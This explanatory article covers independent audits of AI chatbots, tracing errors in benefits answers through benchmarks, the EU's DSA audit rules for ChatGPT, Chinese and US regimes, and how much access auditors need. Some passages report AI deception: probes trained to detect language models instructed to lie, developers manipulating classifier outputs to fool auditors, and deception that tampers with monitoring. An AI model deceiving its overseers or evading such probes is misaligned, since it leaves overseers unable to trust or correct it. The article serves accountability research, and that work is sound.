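# Independent audits of generative AI services and their effect on information quality

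## What is an independent audit of a generative AI service?

In an independent audit of a generative AI service, someone with no stake in the outcome examines whether the service meets stated criteria. A generative AI service is a product, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers its users with generated text or images, and its provider is the company that runs it. Outside auditors have long checked company accounts, food supply chains and consumer goods. AI systems get less of this scrutiny (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026), although *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dates the field to a 2014 article called *Auditing Algorithms*. Both works treat false answers as one of several risks, including misuse and leaks of private data, but false answers are the main worry for somebody who uses a chatbot to look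 things up.

### An outdated answer about a maternity grant

Suppose a pregnant woman in Scotland asks a chatbot whether she can get the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a one-off UK government payment towards the cost of a new baby. The chatbot gives a clear and friendly yes, but its answer is out of date because Scotland replaced the grant with its own payment in 2018.

The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, found this mistake when it tested a range of AI models on synthetic but realistic questions about public services. The answer came from Qwen3-32B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. The model may have learned the old rule, or it may have failed to account for where the woman lived, but the answer alone is not enough to tell which.

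She cannot tell it from a correct answer without already knowing the rule she asked about. She may not find out later either, because if she never hears of the Scottish payment, she has no reason to blame the chatbot for missing it. Economists call a product whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using it a credence good. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Institute's findings, describes the harm from such errors as "likely invisible". *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and Birhane, 2026) examines the terms of six generative AI services from the standpoint of an EU consumer and finds that all six disclaim assurances about quality, for paying and non-paying users alike. Similar errors occur in money advice. When the consumer organisation Which? asked about lost pensions, ChatGPT's answer pointed to an advisory service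 that no longer exists.

It matters a good deal which part of the product failed. A model is the trained network that turns one piece of text into another, and its built-in information stops at the end of its training. A service adds standing instructions, a search tool, filters that block some outputs, and an interface. Any of these might have corrected the answer. A search could have found the current guidance, and an instruction to ask where the user lives could have revealed the problem before the service gave any advice.

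Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) shows how much a model's results can depend on the set-up around it. Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, took questions about SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, and had policy experts approve a list of points that a reliable answer should cover. On average, the same models met 28.2% of the points on their own, 32.7% with web search, 52.7% when they could ask follow-up questions, and 58.4% with both. Some of the gain from follow-up questions probably comes from the test's design, because the opening question leaves out circumstances that a good answer depends on, though real people leave them out too. By October 2026, the best model still met only 76.9% of the points with both.

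Disputes about test results are often about this distinction. Over five months in early 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT models about claims it was about to debunk, and counted 39 major errors. It sent the questions through the models' APIs, which are interfaces for software, rather than through a chat window. OpenAI objected that this was not the typical ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when its staff retried them. Full Fact replied, reasonably, that outsiders cannot tell which version of a chatbot people are using. The Open Data Institute's test also used APIs and gave the model only a basic instruction. The grant error is therefore a finding about a model, and a consumer service that uses the same model might or might not repeat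 it.

### Audits and other kinds of test

People use "audit" loosely for almost any test of an AI system. Brundage and colleagues are more precise, and use "assessment" as the umbrella term. An evaluation measures or describes a property of a system or the organisation that runs it, while verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An evaluation might find that a chatbot answers four in five questions about Scottish benefits correctly, but judging whether that is good enough requires a standard.

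A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions, an answer key and a scoring rule. Majithia and colleagues created theirs, CitizenQuery-UK, by having a model write 22,066 questions and answers from the text of the government website gov.uk. A second model breaks each answer under test into separate claims and checks them against the facts in the key. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when the key supports the answer's claims and the answer covers the key's facts. Benchmarks are good for comparing models and for repeating the comparison later, but they are poor evidence about any single answer. Qwen3-32B, the model that got the maternity grant wrong, had a median score of 0.92, and the test recorded no case in which it declined to answer. The researchers also concede that changes to government guidance will put the key out of date almost as soon as they release it.

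Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. Some users did this without being asked during the public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 attempts to trick the assistant into an inappropriate or harmful reply, all of which the safeguards stopped. Red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists, but it does not measure how often ordinary users encounter it, and failing to find a weakness does not prove that the system is sound.

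An audit may draw on all of these, but it involves more. Mökander and colleagues define auditing as methodically collecting and weighing evidence about an organisation or system, then reporting to the people whom the findings concern. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the core of an audit as comparing how a product behaves with clearly stated expectations. In the maternity case, the expectation might be that answers about benefits match the guidance in force where the user lives, or else tell the user to check. The auditor would sample answers, read the provider's records, perhaps interview staff, and conclude whether the service met the criterion over a given period.

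An audit's conclusion has limits that the public tends to overlook. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what the auditor agreed to check. No audit can guarantee that a service's next answer will be right. The assurance level, which is how much confidence the conclusion deserves, depends on how much access the auditor had and how much work the auditor did. An audit also becomes out of date when the provider changes the model or the search tool.

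Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare a system with set benchmarks, from risk audits, which ask open-ended questions about what could go wrong. They also warn against confusing an audit with certification, which needs predefined standards and an institution to protect the integrity of the process. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), which argues for certifying AI systems, regulation sets the legal minimum, standards turn it into technical specifications, and certification checks products against those specifications.

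### Who does the checking

Raji and colleagues describe the conventional way of classifying audits, which is by the auditor's relation to the company. In a first-party assessment, a company examines its own product. The Government Digital Service did this with GOV.UK Chat, and reports that accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90%. Its assessors knew the system well and could look at real conversations, which outsiders rarely can. But the team that built the product also chose the measure and published the results, so readers have to take a lot on trust.

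A customer, or someone the customer hires, carries out a second-party assessment, usually to check that the supplier has kept to its contract. Public bodies have growing reason to carry out these assessments. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) describes US states introducing chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme, while advocates warn there is little evidence of safeguards. A state that tested such a chatbot before paying for it could conclude that it met the state's terms. But those terms might not cover what matters most to claimants, and the state would have no duty to tell anyone else what it found.

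In a third-party audit, someone independent of both the provider and its customers assesses the service against stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that others can use. Some people also use the term for work by a consultant the company has hired, but Raji and colleagues note that such work may not count as external oversight.

Tests by charities, journalists and academics are independent but, by convention, are not audits. For example, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British body that publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, put some common tax questions to GOV.UK Chat in May 2026 and reported the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). One question asked whether somebody with a £33,000 pension had to repay a winter heating payment. The answer began with an unqualified no, though the £35,000 limit applies to a person's total taxable income, not just their pension.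 LITRG thought accuracy on tax looked lower than the official 90%, but added that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The test is useful evidence of a weakness, but it cannot overturn or confirm the official figure. According to Full Fact, no independent public-interest mechanism yet exists to evaluate these services systematically.

### Three layers of audit

An auditor also has to decide what to look at. Mökander and colleagues propose three layers of auditing: governance audits of the company that develops the system, model audits before the model goes into products, and application audits of the products themselves.

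In the maternity case, a governance audit would examine the provider's organisation. It would check who is responsible when answers about public services go wrong, whether users' complaints reach someone who can act on them, and whether the company recorded the model's purpose and how staff tested it. This kind of audit needs the deepest access to documents, premises and people.

A model audit would test the technical system rather than the organisation, using access close to that of the system's developers. It could look for Scottish rules in the training data, measure the model's accuracy on benefits questions, and reword the maternity question in a dozen ways to check whether the answer changes. Its report should list known weaknesses, such as mixing up rules from different parts of the UK.

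An application audit would examine the product the woman used. It has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the developer intended for the model. In the impact audit, the auditor studies the product's effects, regardless of its design and purpose, including how often claimants get wrong answers, which claimants get them, and how the errors harm them. The auditor would find out whether the search tool fetched the current page and whether the chatbot ever asked where she lived.

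The layers are meant to inform one another. The application auditor checks the weaknesses that the model audit reports, and records of wrong answers in the live product go back to the people who revise the model. An auditor who examines only one layer risks judging the whole by that part, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error.

The scheme is a proposed design, not a record of completed audits, and its creators argue for it from practice in IT auditing and systems engineering. They would require governance and model audits of every provider of generative models but use application audits more selectively, which is poorly suited to checking accuracy. This approach makes sense for a risk such as private data leaking out of a training set. But a wrong answer about a grant reaches the user through the application, and the Vals AI results suggest that a model's score alone is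 a poor guide to how the finished service will perform.

### Information quality and reliance

In this field, "information quality" can mean the quality of a service's answers (whether they are accurate, current, complete and well sourced) or the quality of information on the web, from which models and search tools draw. The maternity answer was bad even though correct guidance was freely available on gov.uk. By contrast, in a sample conversation that Vals AI published, a model with web search could not find out from Missouri's public pages which of two federal rules the state applies to unspent food benefits. Its answer included this limitation and a recommendation to plan for the stricter rule. A better model would not have helped much, because the state had not published the necessary information.

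The effect of an AI's answers depends largely on whether people rely on them, meaning that they accept the answers or act on them. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject or check wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting an answer that is wrong or that needed checking, and underreliance is rejecting a right one.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) provides real numbers for each case. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits and gave them 45 multiple-choice questions about food benefits. For 94 of the caseworkers, each question came with a chatbot suggestion that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. The percentages below are derived from the results on the 35 questions, mostly hard ones, for which some participants saw a wrong suggestion.

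| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | Appropriate reliance: 73% | Underreliance: 27% |
| **Answer is wrong** | Overreliance: at most 81% | Appropriate reliance: at least 19% |

The top row is exact because only one option was correct, so anyone who answered wrongly had rejected a correct suggestion. The bottom row gives only limits because some people may have rejected the wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong option. Caseworkers with no chatbot got 38% of these questions right, so a wrong suggestion roughly halved their accuracy. On easy questions it cut accuracy from 75% to 30%. Some of the underreliance may reflect inattention rather than distrust, since over a third of the participants failed an attention check. Still, the caseworkers' impressions of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its actual accuracy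 (0.04). They had four years' experience on average, and a first-time claimant is unlikely to do better.

### Three routes from an audit to better information

An audit changes nothing by itself. It might improve information by three routes.

- **Through users.** Published results or a certification label could tell people which services to trust, and on which subjects, so that their reliance better matches the quality of the answers.
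- **Through providers.** A company might correct the faults that an auditor finds, or compete for a better result. Mökander and colleagues cite a precedent from facial analysis, where companies quickly improved their systems after researchers published the error rates for darker-skinned women.
- **Through the supply of sources.** Audits might affect what gets published on the web and which pages AI services draw on. Full Fact saw some chatbots correct themselves once its fact checks were online, while one Gemini model backed a false claim about King Charles with links to fake news articles.

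The routes can work separately: a provider may fix a fault that an auditor reports even if no user ever reads the audit.

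## Which services must be audited, and under what rules?

In most of the world, the company that runs a chatbot decides whether to allow an outside audit. The main exception is the European Union. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and the largest must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, extended that duty to ChatGPT. ChatGPT was the first generative AI service to come under these rules, according to *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, a briefing by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

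### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA's heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates, and it can designate any with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT. The Commission lists this as OpenAI's own figure and reserves judgement on how it was calculated. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the figure counts only people who used ChatGPT's web search, so the chatbot's full audience is larger. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives a more recent search figure of about 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, up from 120.4 million a year earlier.

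Lawyers had been arguing since 2023 about whether a chatbot could be a search engine under the DSA. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", so a service that gives written answers instead of a list of links can qualify. The European Commission's published reasoning is two sentences long and appears in a press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. The Commission says that ChatGPT responds to prompts "including by searching the web" and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

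That leaves open what happens when ChatGPT answers without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, cite an estimate that it searches for 46% of queries, and argue that the rest should count too. They reason that a model trained on much of the internet meets the same need for information as a search engine, even though nobody can trace its answers back to particular sites. The wording of the definition weighs against this argument, because a model that answers from its training alone is not searching any websites. The EU's separate AI Act also gives them little support, since the example in its explanatory notes is a chatbot that searches the web and works the results into its answer.

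Vermeulen and Lemoine see another way the DSA could cover ChatGPT's chat function. It requires a provider to assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function might be one of those. The Commission has also said that designation lets it investigate "any related system". But Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not for its messaging, a precedent OpenAI could cite. An OpenAI spokesperson used narrow wording in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, saying that "ChatGPT search operates as a search service under the DSA". The full text of the decision might settle whether the chat function is covered, but the Commission had not published it by 6 November 2026.

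The answer affects how much an audit can find. If ChatGPT searches for a benefit rule and misreads the official page, the audit clearly covers the error. If it repeats an old rule from its training, which is one possible cause of the maternity grant mistake, OpenAI could argue that the audit doesn't cover the error. If the 46% estimate is right, accepting that argument would exclude more than half of all queries from the audit.

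Sources also differ on when the duties begin. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, gives the end of December 2026, while the European Commission's own notice sets a deadline of four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The Commission's date is more authoritative, but its notice doesn't specify a day. Under Article 33 of the DSA, the four months run from when the Commission notified the provider, which may not be the day it told the public.

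Most other chatbots fall outside the audit requirement. Of the three that Full Fact tested, ChatGPT is the only one the Commission has designated in its own right. The list includes Google Search but not the Gemini app, and the social network X but not Grok, which is built into X. The Commission did open an investigation into Grok on X in January 2026. This fits its earlier position. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports that the Commission said AI models could fall under the DSA if a designated service had integrated them. A popular stand-alone chatbot does not have to be audited until its search function passes 45 million EU users, regardless of the quality of its answers.

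### How a DSA audit works

The provider chooses and pays the auditor. Article 37, in the final text from the Council of the European Union (2022), limits the choice. The auditor must have no conflict of interest. It must not have sold the provider other services on the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after. It may not audit the same provider under the DSA for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. It also needs technical competence and expertise in risk management, which several firms can supply between them. Article 37 requires no licence, although Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* describes the auditors as accredited. The provider checks whether its candidate qualifies.

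The auditor checks whether the provider complies with all the duties in Chapter III of the DSA. These include keeping a public archive of advertisements, publishing transparency reports, and assessing and reducing "systemic risks". The duty on systemic risks matters most for wrong answers. If the provider has signed a voluntary code of conduct under the DSA, the auditor also checks whether it has kept those commitments. The provider must give the auditor access to its data, premises, staff and test systems.

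The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules. It requires "reasonable" assurance, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. Before the work starts, the provider gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor must base the audit criteria on that information. This is probably the weakest point of the procedure for anyone interested in accuracy.

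Suppose OpenAI treated nine correct answers in ten about public benefits as adequate control of the risk. An auditor could confirm that ChatGPT met this benchmark and still think it too low. Under the regulation, the auditor would then add remarks about the benchmark, and the conclusion would become "positive with comments" rather than automatically negative. The auditor has some freedom, because other articles require a judgement on whether the provider identified its risks appropriately and whether its countermeasures are effective. But an auditor who wants to reject a benchmark has to rely on general words such as "appropriate" and "effective", while the company can point to a specific number.

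The rules on testing also leave auditors discretion. An auditor must test the provider's internal controls, such as its procedures for catching errors. The binding articles require tests of whether the provider meets its duties, including tests of the algorithms involved, only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers tests necessary. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, go further and recommend tests for algorithmic systems, including adversarial tests and independent attempts to reproduce a provider's accuracy results. For chat functions built on language models, they advise the auditor to examine the provider's controls first and choose tests according to how robust those controls are. Under the same rules, one auditor could put thousands of questions to the chatbot while another mostly reads about OpenAI's own testing.

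For each duty, the auditor concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, the report must explain why. The overall opinion is negative if any conclusion is negative, and can be no better than "positive with comments" if any conclusion has comments. A reader who sees only the overall opinion learns little, because a faulty advertising archive and a hopeless risk assessment would both make it negative.

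When the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends specific measures and a timetable. The provider has one month to reply with an "audit implementation report". It may refuse a recommendation, but must then give its reasons and describe what it has done instead.

The provider sends the reports to the Commission and to the regulator in the country where it is established, which for OpenAI is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. Article 42, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825*, requires the provider to publish them within three months of receiving the audit report. The provider may leave out of the public version anything that is confidential or might endanger security or harm users, but the regulators get the full text and the reasons for each cut.

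ChatGPT's first audited period starts in January 2027, when the duties begin, and the auditor has up to a year from then to complete the report. OpenAI then has three months to publish it, so the public might not read it until spring 2028. OpenAI has to complete its first risk assessment by January 2027, but the deadline for publishing that also depends on the audit report. By spring 2028, OpenAI will probably have replaced the models that the auditor examined early in 2027. The regulation requires auditors to take account of changes to the service when they choose samples, which helps them describe the year fairly, but the results still won't be current when they are published.

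A negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to a fine. The Commission must establish an infringement itself, using the audit as one of several sources of evidence. It can then fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains. By November 2026 it had fined three services under the DSA: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). Temu's case is the most relevant to chatbots because the shopping platform was fined for failing to properly assess the risks from illegal products. That fine came almost two years after the Commission designated Temu.

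### When a wrong answer is a systemic risk

Article 34's list of systemic risks covers illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, civic discourse, elections, public security, public health, minors and people's well-being. Inaccuracy is not on the list, so false answers count as a systemic risk only if they involve illegal content or cause one of these harms.

Some wrong answers would qualify easily. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election could affect the vote, and one that gives wrong doses of medicine could affect public health. An outdated answer about a benefit is harder to place. It probably fits best under consumer protection, which Article 34 includes among the fundamental rights. Article 34 also lists freedom of expression and information. One could argue that people cannot exercise that freedom well with bad information, but this stretches a right that usually protects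 people against censorship.

The harm must also be systemic, but the DSA sets no threshold for that. Providers must weigh how severe and how likely each risk is. One parent missing one grant would hardly count, but a tendency to give people the wrong country's rules might if it affected even a small share of 185 million users. Article 34 requires providers to consider regional and linguistic aspects, including those particular to one member state, so a risk assessment that reported only an average across all languages would be open to criticism.

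Vermeulen and Lemoine argue more broadly that Article 34 allows regulators to examine the entire design of a general-purpose model, from its training data to the ranking of its outputs, because that design directly affects the reliability of the information millions of people get from it. They rely partly on a recital about how algorithms amplify and select content. The recital fits errors caused by ChatGPT selecting a poor source, but it fits invented facts less well.

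If OpenAI lists inaccurate answers as a risk, the delegated regulation requires the auditor to examine how the company judged the risk's probability and severity, what evidence it used, and whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected. The auditor must also compare how OpenAI dealt with the risk before and after introducing countermeasures. For a chatbot, the natural way to do this is to measure error rates at both points, but the regulation does not require this, and OpenAI could instead show that it had added a warning or retrained a team. If OpenAI leaves inaccuracy out of its assessment, the auditor can still object that the company failed to identify a risk.

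The DSA sets no standard for how often answers must be right, largely because its drafters were thinking of companies that carry other people's words. For such companies, the main legal question is whether content is unlawful. Most false statements are lawful, and a rule that made platforms remove them would have put private companies, and the officials supervising them, in charge of deciding what is true. Article 35 therefore requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures and to consider the effects on fundamental rights. This is largely a duty to take suitable steps, not to achieve a particular result. The DSA does require accuracy figures in transparency reports, but only for the automated tools that moderate content.

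The free-speech argument is weaker for a chatbot, which writes its own answers, because correcting them does not remove any user's post. A general pass mark would still be difficult to set, since an error rate that is tolerable for film trivia would be alarming for drug interactions. The Commission could provide some guidance without changing the law. Article 35 allows it to publish guidelines on particular risks after a public consultation, and auditors may use these when they comment on a provider's benchmarks. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, observes that AI providers currently have little guidance. It also expects the duty to reassess risks before launching important new functions to be a heavier burden for these companies because they update their models so often. The DSA applies this duty to functions "likely to have a critical impact" on the risks, but does not say whether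 replacing the model behind an existing chatbot counts.

### The first rounds of platform audits

The first audit reports under the DSA appeared in late 2024 and covered the 17 platforms and two search engines that the Commission had designated in April 2023. Large accountancy firms conducted most of the audits. Auditors recorded breaches at several services and recommended changes.

Researchers and civil society groups were disappointed, above all by the treatment of systemic risks. Auditors tended to focus more on whether a company had followed a process for assessing risks than on whether the risks had become smaller. This is unsurprising, since the criteria were based on the companies' own benchmarks and the audit firms' traditional business is checking accounts and controls. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on duties that the Commission was already investigating, which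 is understandable but left gaps where the public had most reason to want an independent view.

The reports were also difficult to compare. When the European Commission introduced the audit rules, it said that publication would offer "a comparative basis for public scrutiny". The common template helps, but two services can both receive a positive conclusion for meeting quite different benchmarks. Chatbots would have the same problem if the Commission designated a second one. Auditors could conclude that both providers adequately control the risk of wrong answers by their own measures, and readers might still not know which chatbot is wrong more often.

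### Other rules in the EU, China and the United States

Governments have written several other sets of rules for testing AI. The table compares them with the DSA.

| Rules | Who checks | Against what | How often | Is accuracy covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU: Digital Services Act** | Independent auditor chosen by the provider | DSA duties, with criteria based on the provider's benchmarks | At least yearly | Only where errors create a systemic risk |
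| **EU: code of practice for general-purpose AI** | The provider and, with exceptions, independent evaluators | Severe risks from the most advanced models | As part of each model's risk assessment | No |
| **China: security assessment** | The provider or an outside body it hires, before a regulator's review | A list of 31 risks, with test questions | Before launch and after major updates | Yes, but with little weight |
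| **California and New York: frontier AI laws** | No compulsory outside auditor | The developer's own safety framework | No audit cycle | No |
| **US: proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act** | The federal government | Dangers such as loss of control and weaponisation | Before deployment | No |

Companies can sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, signatories should have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test these models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe with regard to the risk in question. It can also do so if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none.

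The code's terms cover evaluating a model, which is not the same as auditing a service. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to information quality, but it refers to influencing people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or in high-stakes settings. A model could therefore pass every test under the code and still give very poor answers about maternity grants.

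China comes closer to regulating the answers themselves. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers to take effective steps to make generated content more accurate and reliable. An earlier draft would have required content to be true and accurate, which no language model provider could have guaranteed. Services that can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before opening to the public.

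TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, set out how to do the assessment. (A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.) The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It draws at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. A second test uses questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. A third uses harmless questions, of which it may refuse no more than 5%. The last requirement is sensible because a chatbot could otherwise pass by refusing to discuss anything difficult.

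The provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. It then submits the results to the regulator, which can run its own tests.

Inaccurate content is one of the 31 risks, but the document lists it as a concern mainly for sensitive uses such as medical or financial information. It requires a minimum of 20 questions on inaccuracy, which is 1% of a 2,000-question bank. A service that got all 20 wrong would lose only about one percentage point and could still reach the 90% needed to pass. The pass rate therefore mostly reflects whether a Chinese chatbot avoids content that the authorities consider unsafe, and doesn't measure how often its answers are correct.

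State legislators in the United States have repeatedly proposed compulsory audits, but the requirements were vetoed or removed before becoming law. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly third-party audits of developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, for a time included an audit requirement that would have started in 2030, but legislators deleted it before Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. New York's RAISE Act also began with a yearly third-party audit requirement, which was removed before the bill became law.

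Restoring the audits would have done little for accuracy, because both laws are about catastrophes such as mass deaths or enormous economic damage. Congress has not required accuracy audits either. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would make developers of advanced systems submit to a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment. The testers would be independent of the companies, but they would look for systems that escape control or help build weapons. Americans who want to know how often a chatbot is wrong about food benefits must rely on what providers choose to publish and on volunteers' tests.

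## What access do auditors need, and what do they get?

From January 2027, the DSA will oblige OpenAI to open its data, premises and test systems to its auditor. Most other people who test chatbots get much less access, and many see only what any customer sees. This matters less for counting wrong answers than for explaining them, which takes more access.

### What each kind of access reveals

Auditors classify access to a model by how much of the model they can see. With black-box access they see only the system's answers, with white-box access they see the model's full internals, and gray-box access is anything in between. An auditor of a service may also want the company's records and time with its staff. Each of these would reveal something different about the outdated maternity grant answer.

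In the public chat window, the auditor sees what the woman in Scotland would have seen, including any links, warnings or questions about where she lives. Testing there is slow, and the window doesn't show why an error occurred. It also doesn't reliably show which model answered, because companies can route users to different models and can change the routing for some users or at certain times of day, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

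The API lets an auditor send thousands of questions to a named version of a model and repeat them later. An auditor could ask about the grant in dozens of wordings, on behalf of claimants in every part of the UK. But the API leaves out the instructions and filters that the provider adds to its chat product.

Some APIs also return the model's internal probabilities. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability. If "yes" had a probability of 0.55, the friendly answer about the grant was close to a coin toss, whereas at 0.99 the model would almost always choose "yes". But these probabilities only measure how likely a token is to come next, and a model can give a very high probability to a false statement.

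Activations are the numbers a model computes in its internal layers as it processes text. Researchers train a small separate network, called a probe, to find patterns in them, such as those that accompany lying. Full white-box access also includes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. An auditor who also had the training data could look for old pages about the grant.

Auditors could probably explain the error faster with logs. In a service with web search, logs can record whether the search tool ran and which pages it fetched. That would help auditors tell whether the chatbot misread the current guidance or relied on its training. Logs of real conversations also show what people ask and how they phrase it, which test writers otherwise have to guess.

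Documents and interviews can show what the company knew, such as whether staff measured a high error rate in answers about benefits that differ between parts of the UK and launched the product anyway. Interviews also help the auditor find out whether employees follow the written procedures. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had some of this material when it reviewed a risk report by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists among its evidence five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

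### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The dates and costs in the table are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could miss | Feasible? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1: Limited** | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a system, including word probabilities; some internal information; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Yes, with early pilots complete | $300,000–$600,000 |
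| **2: Moderate** | Months at least | Gray-box access; samples of logs and training data; incident records; staff from several departments | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | Expected by mid-2026, with investment | $1 million or more |
| **3: High** | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
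| **4: Very high** | Continuous | Level 3 access plus hardware checks, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. Brundage and colleagues concede that this would not count as an audit under some other industries' standards. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating a sample of the company's own tests. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one the public uses, which would have settled much of the argument between Full Fact and the chatbot companies.

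The two highest levels are for people who suspect the company of deceiving its auditor. Level 4 borrows from arms control, and one use Brundage and colleagues envision is checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Measuring how often a chatbot gets tax questions wrong doesn't require level 4. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for "frontier" AI, meaning systems no more than a year behind the best, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

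The scale rates confidence in how an entire company manages safety and security, so it is poorly suited to audits of accuracy. Three weeks of testing through an API could reveal a lot about a model's errors on benefits questions, even though it would reveal little about the company's secret projects. The DSA uses a different scale, and its "reasonable" assurance has no exact equivalent on this one, although a DSA auditor has roughly the access of level 2.

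### Trading access for questions and computing power

Auditors usually ask for deeper access, which companies usually resist. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much auditors gain from deeper access compared with asking more questions or using more computing power.

The researchers simulated auditors by training probes to carry out three audit tasks, varying each probe's access to the model, data and compute. The lowest level of access was the model's output alone. The next added raw scores or word probabilities, and further levels added the model's hidden layers (the processing stages between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers measured data by the number of queries to the model, and compute by the number of parameters in the probe (the values it can adjust as it learns). They ran every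 combination 64 times.

For one task, the researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort cases into two categories. The probe had to estimate each classifier's unfairness, measured as the gap between its average predictions for two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

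Another task was to detect when a developer manipulated the responses of 1,500 small classifiers. When the auditor sent a query, the developer sometimes substituted the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the classifier's prediction scored about 0.5 regardless of how many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, while a larger probe rarely helped. Adding these average gains to 0.5 gives only about 0.7 with full access.

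The remaining task was to detect lies told by four large language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered true-or-false questions, sometimes under instructions to deceive. Giving the probe access to one hidden layer raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added 0.17 without access to hidden layers, but only 0.06 with it. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

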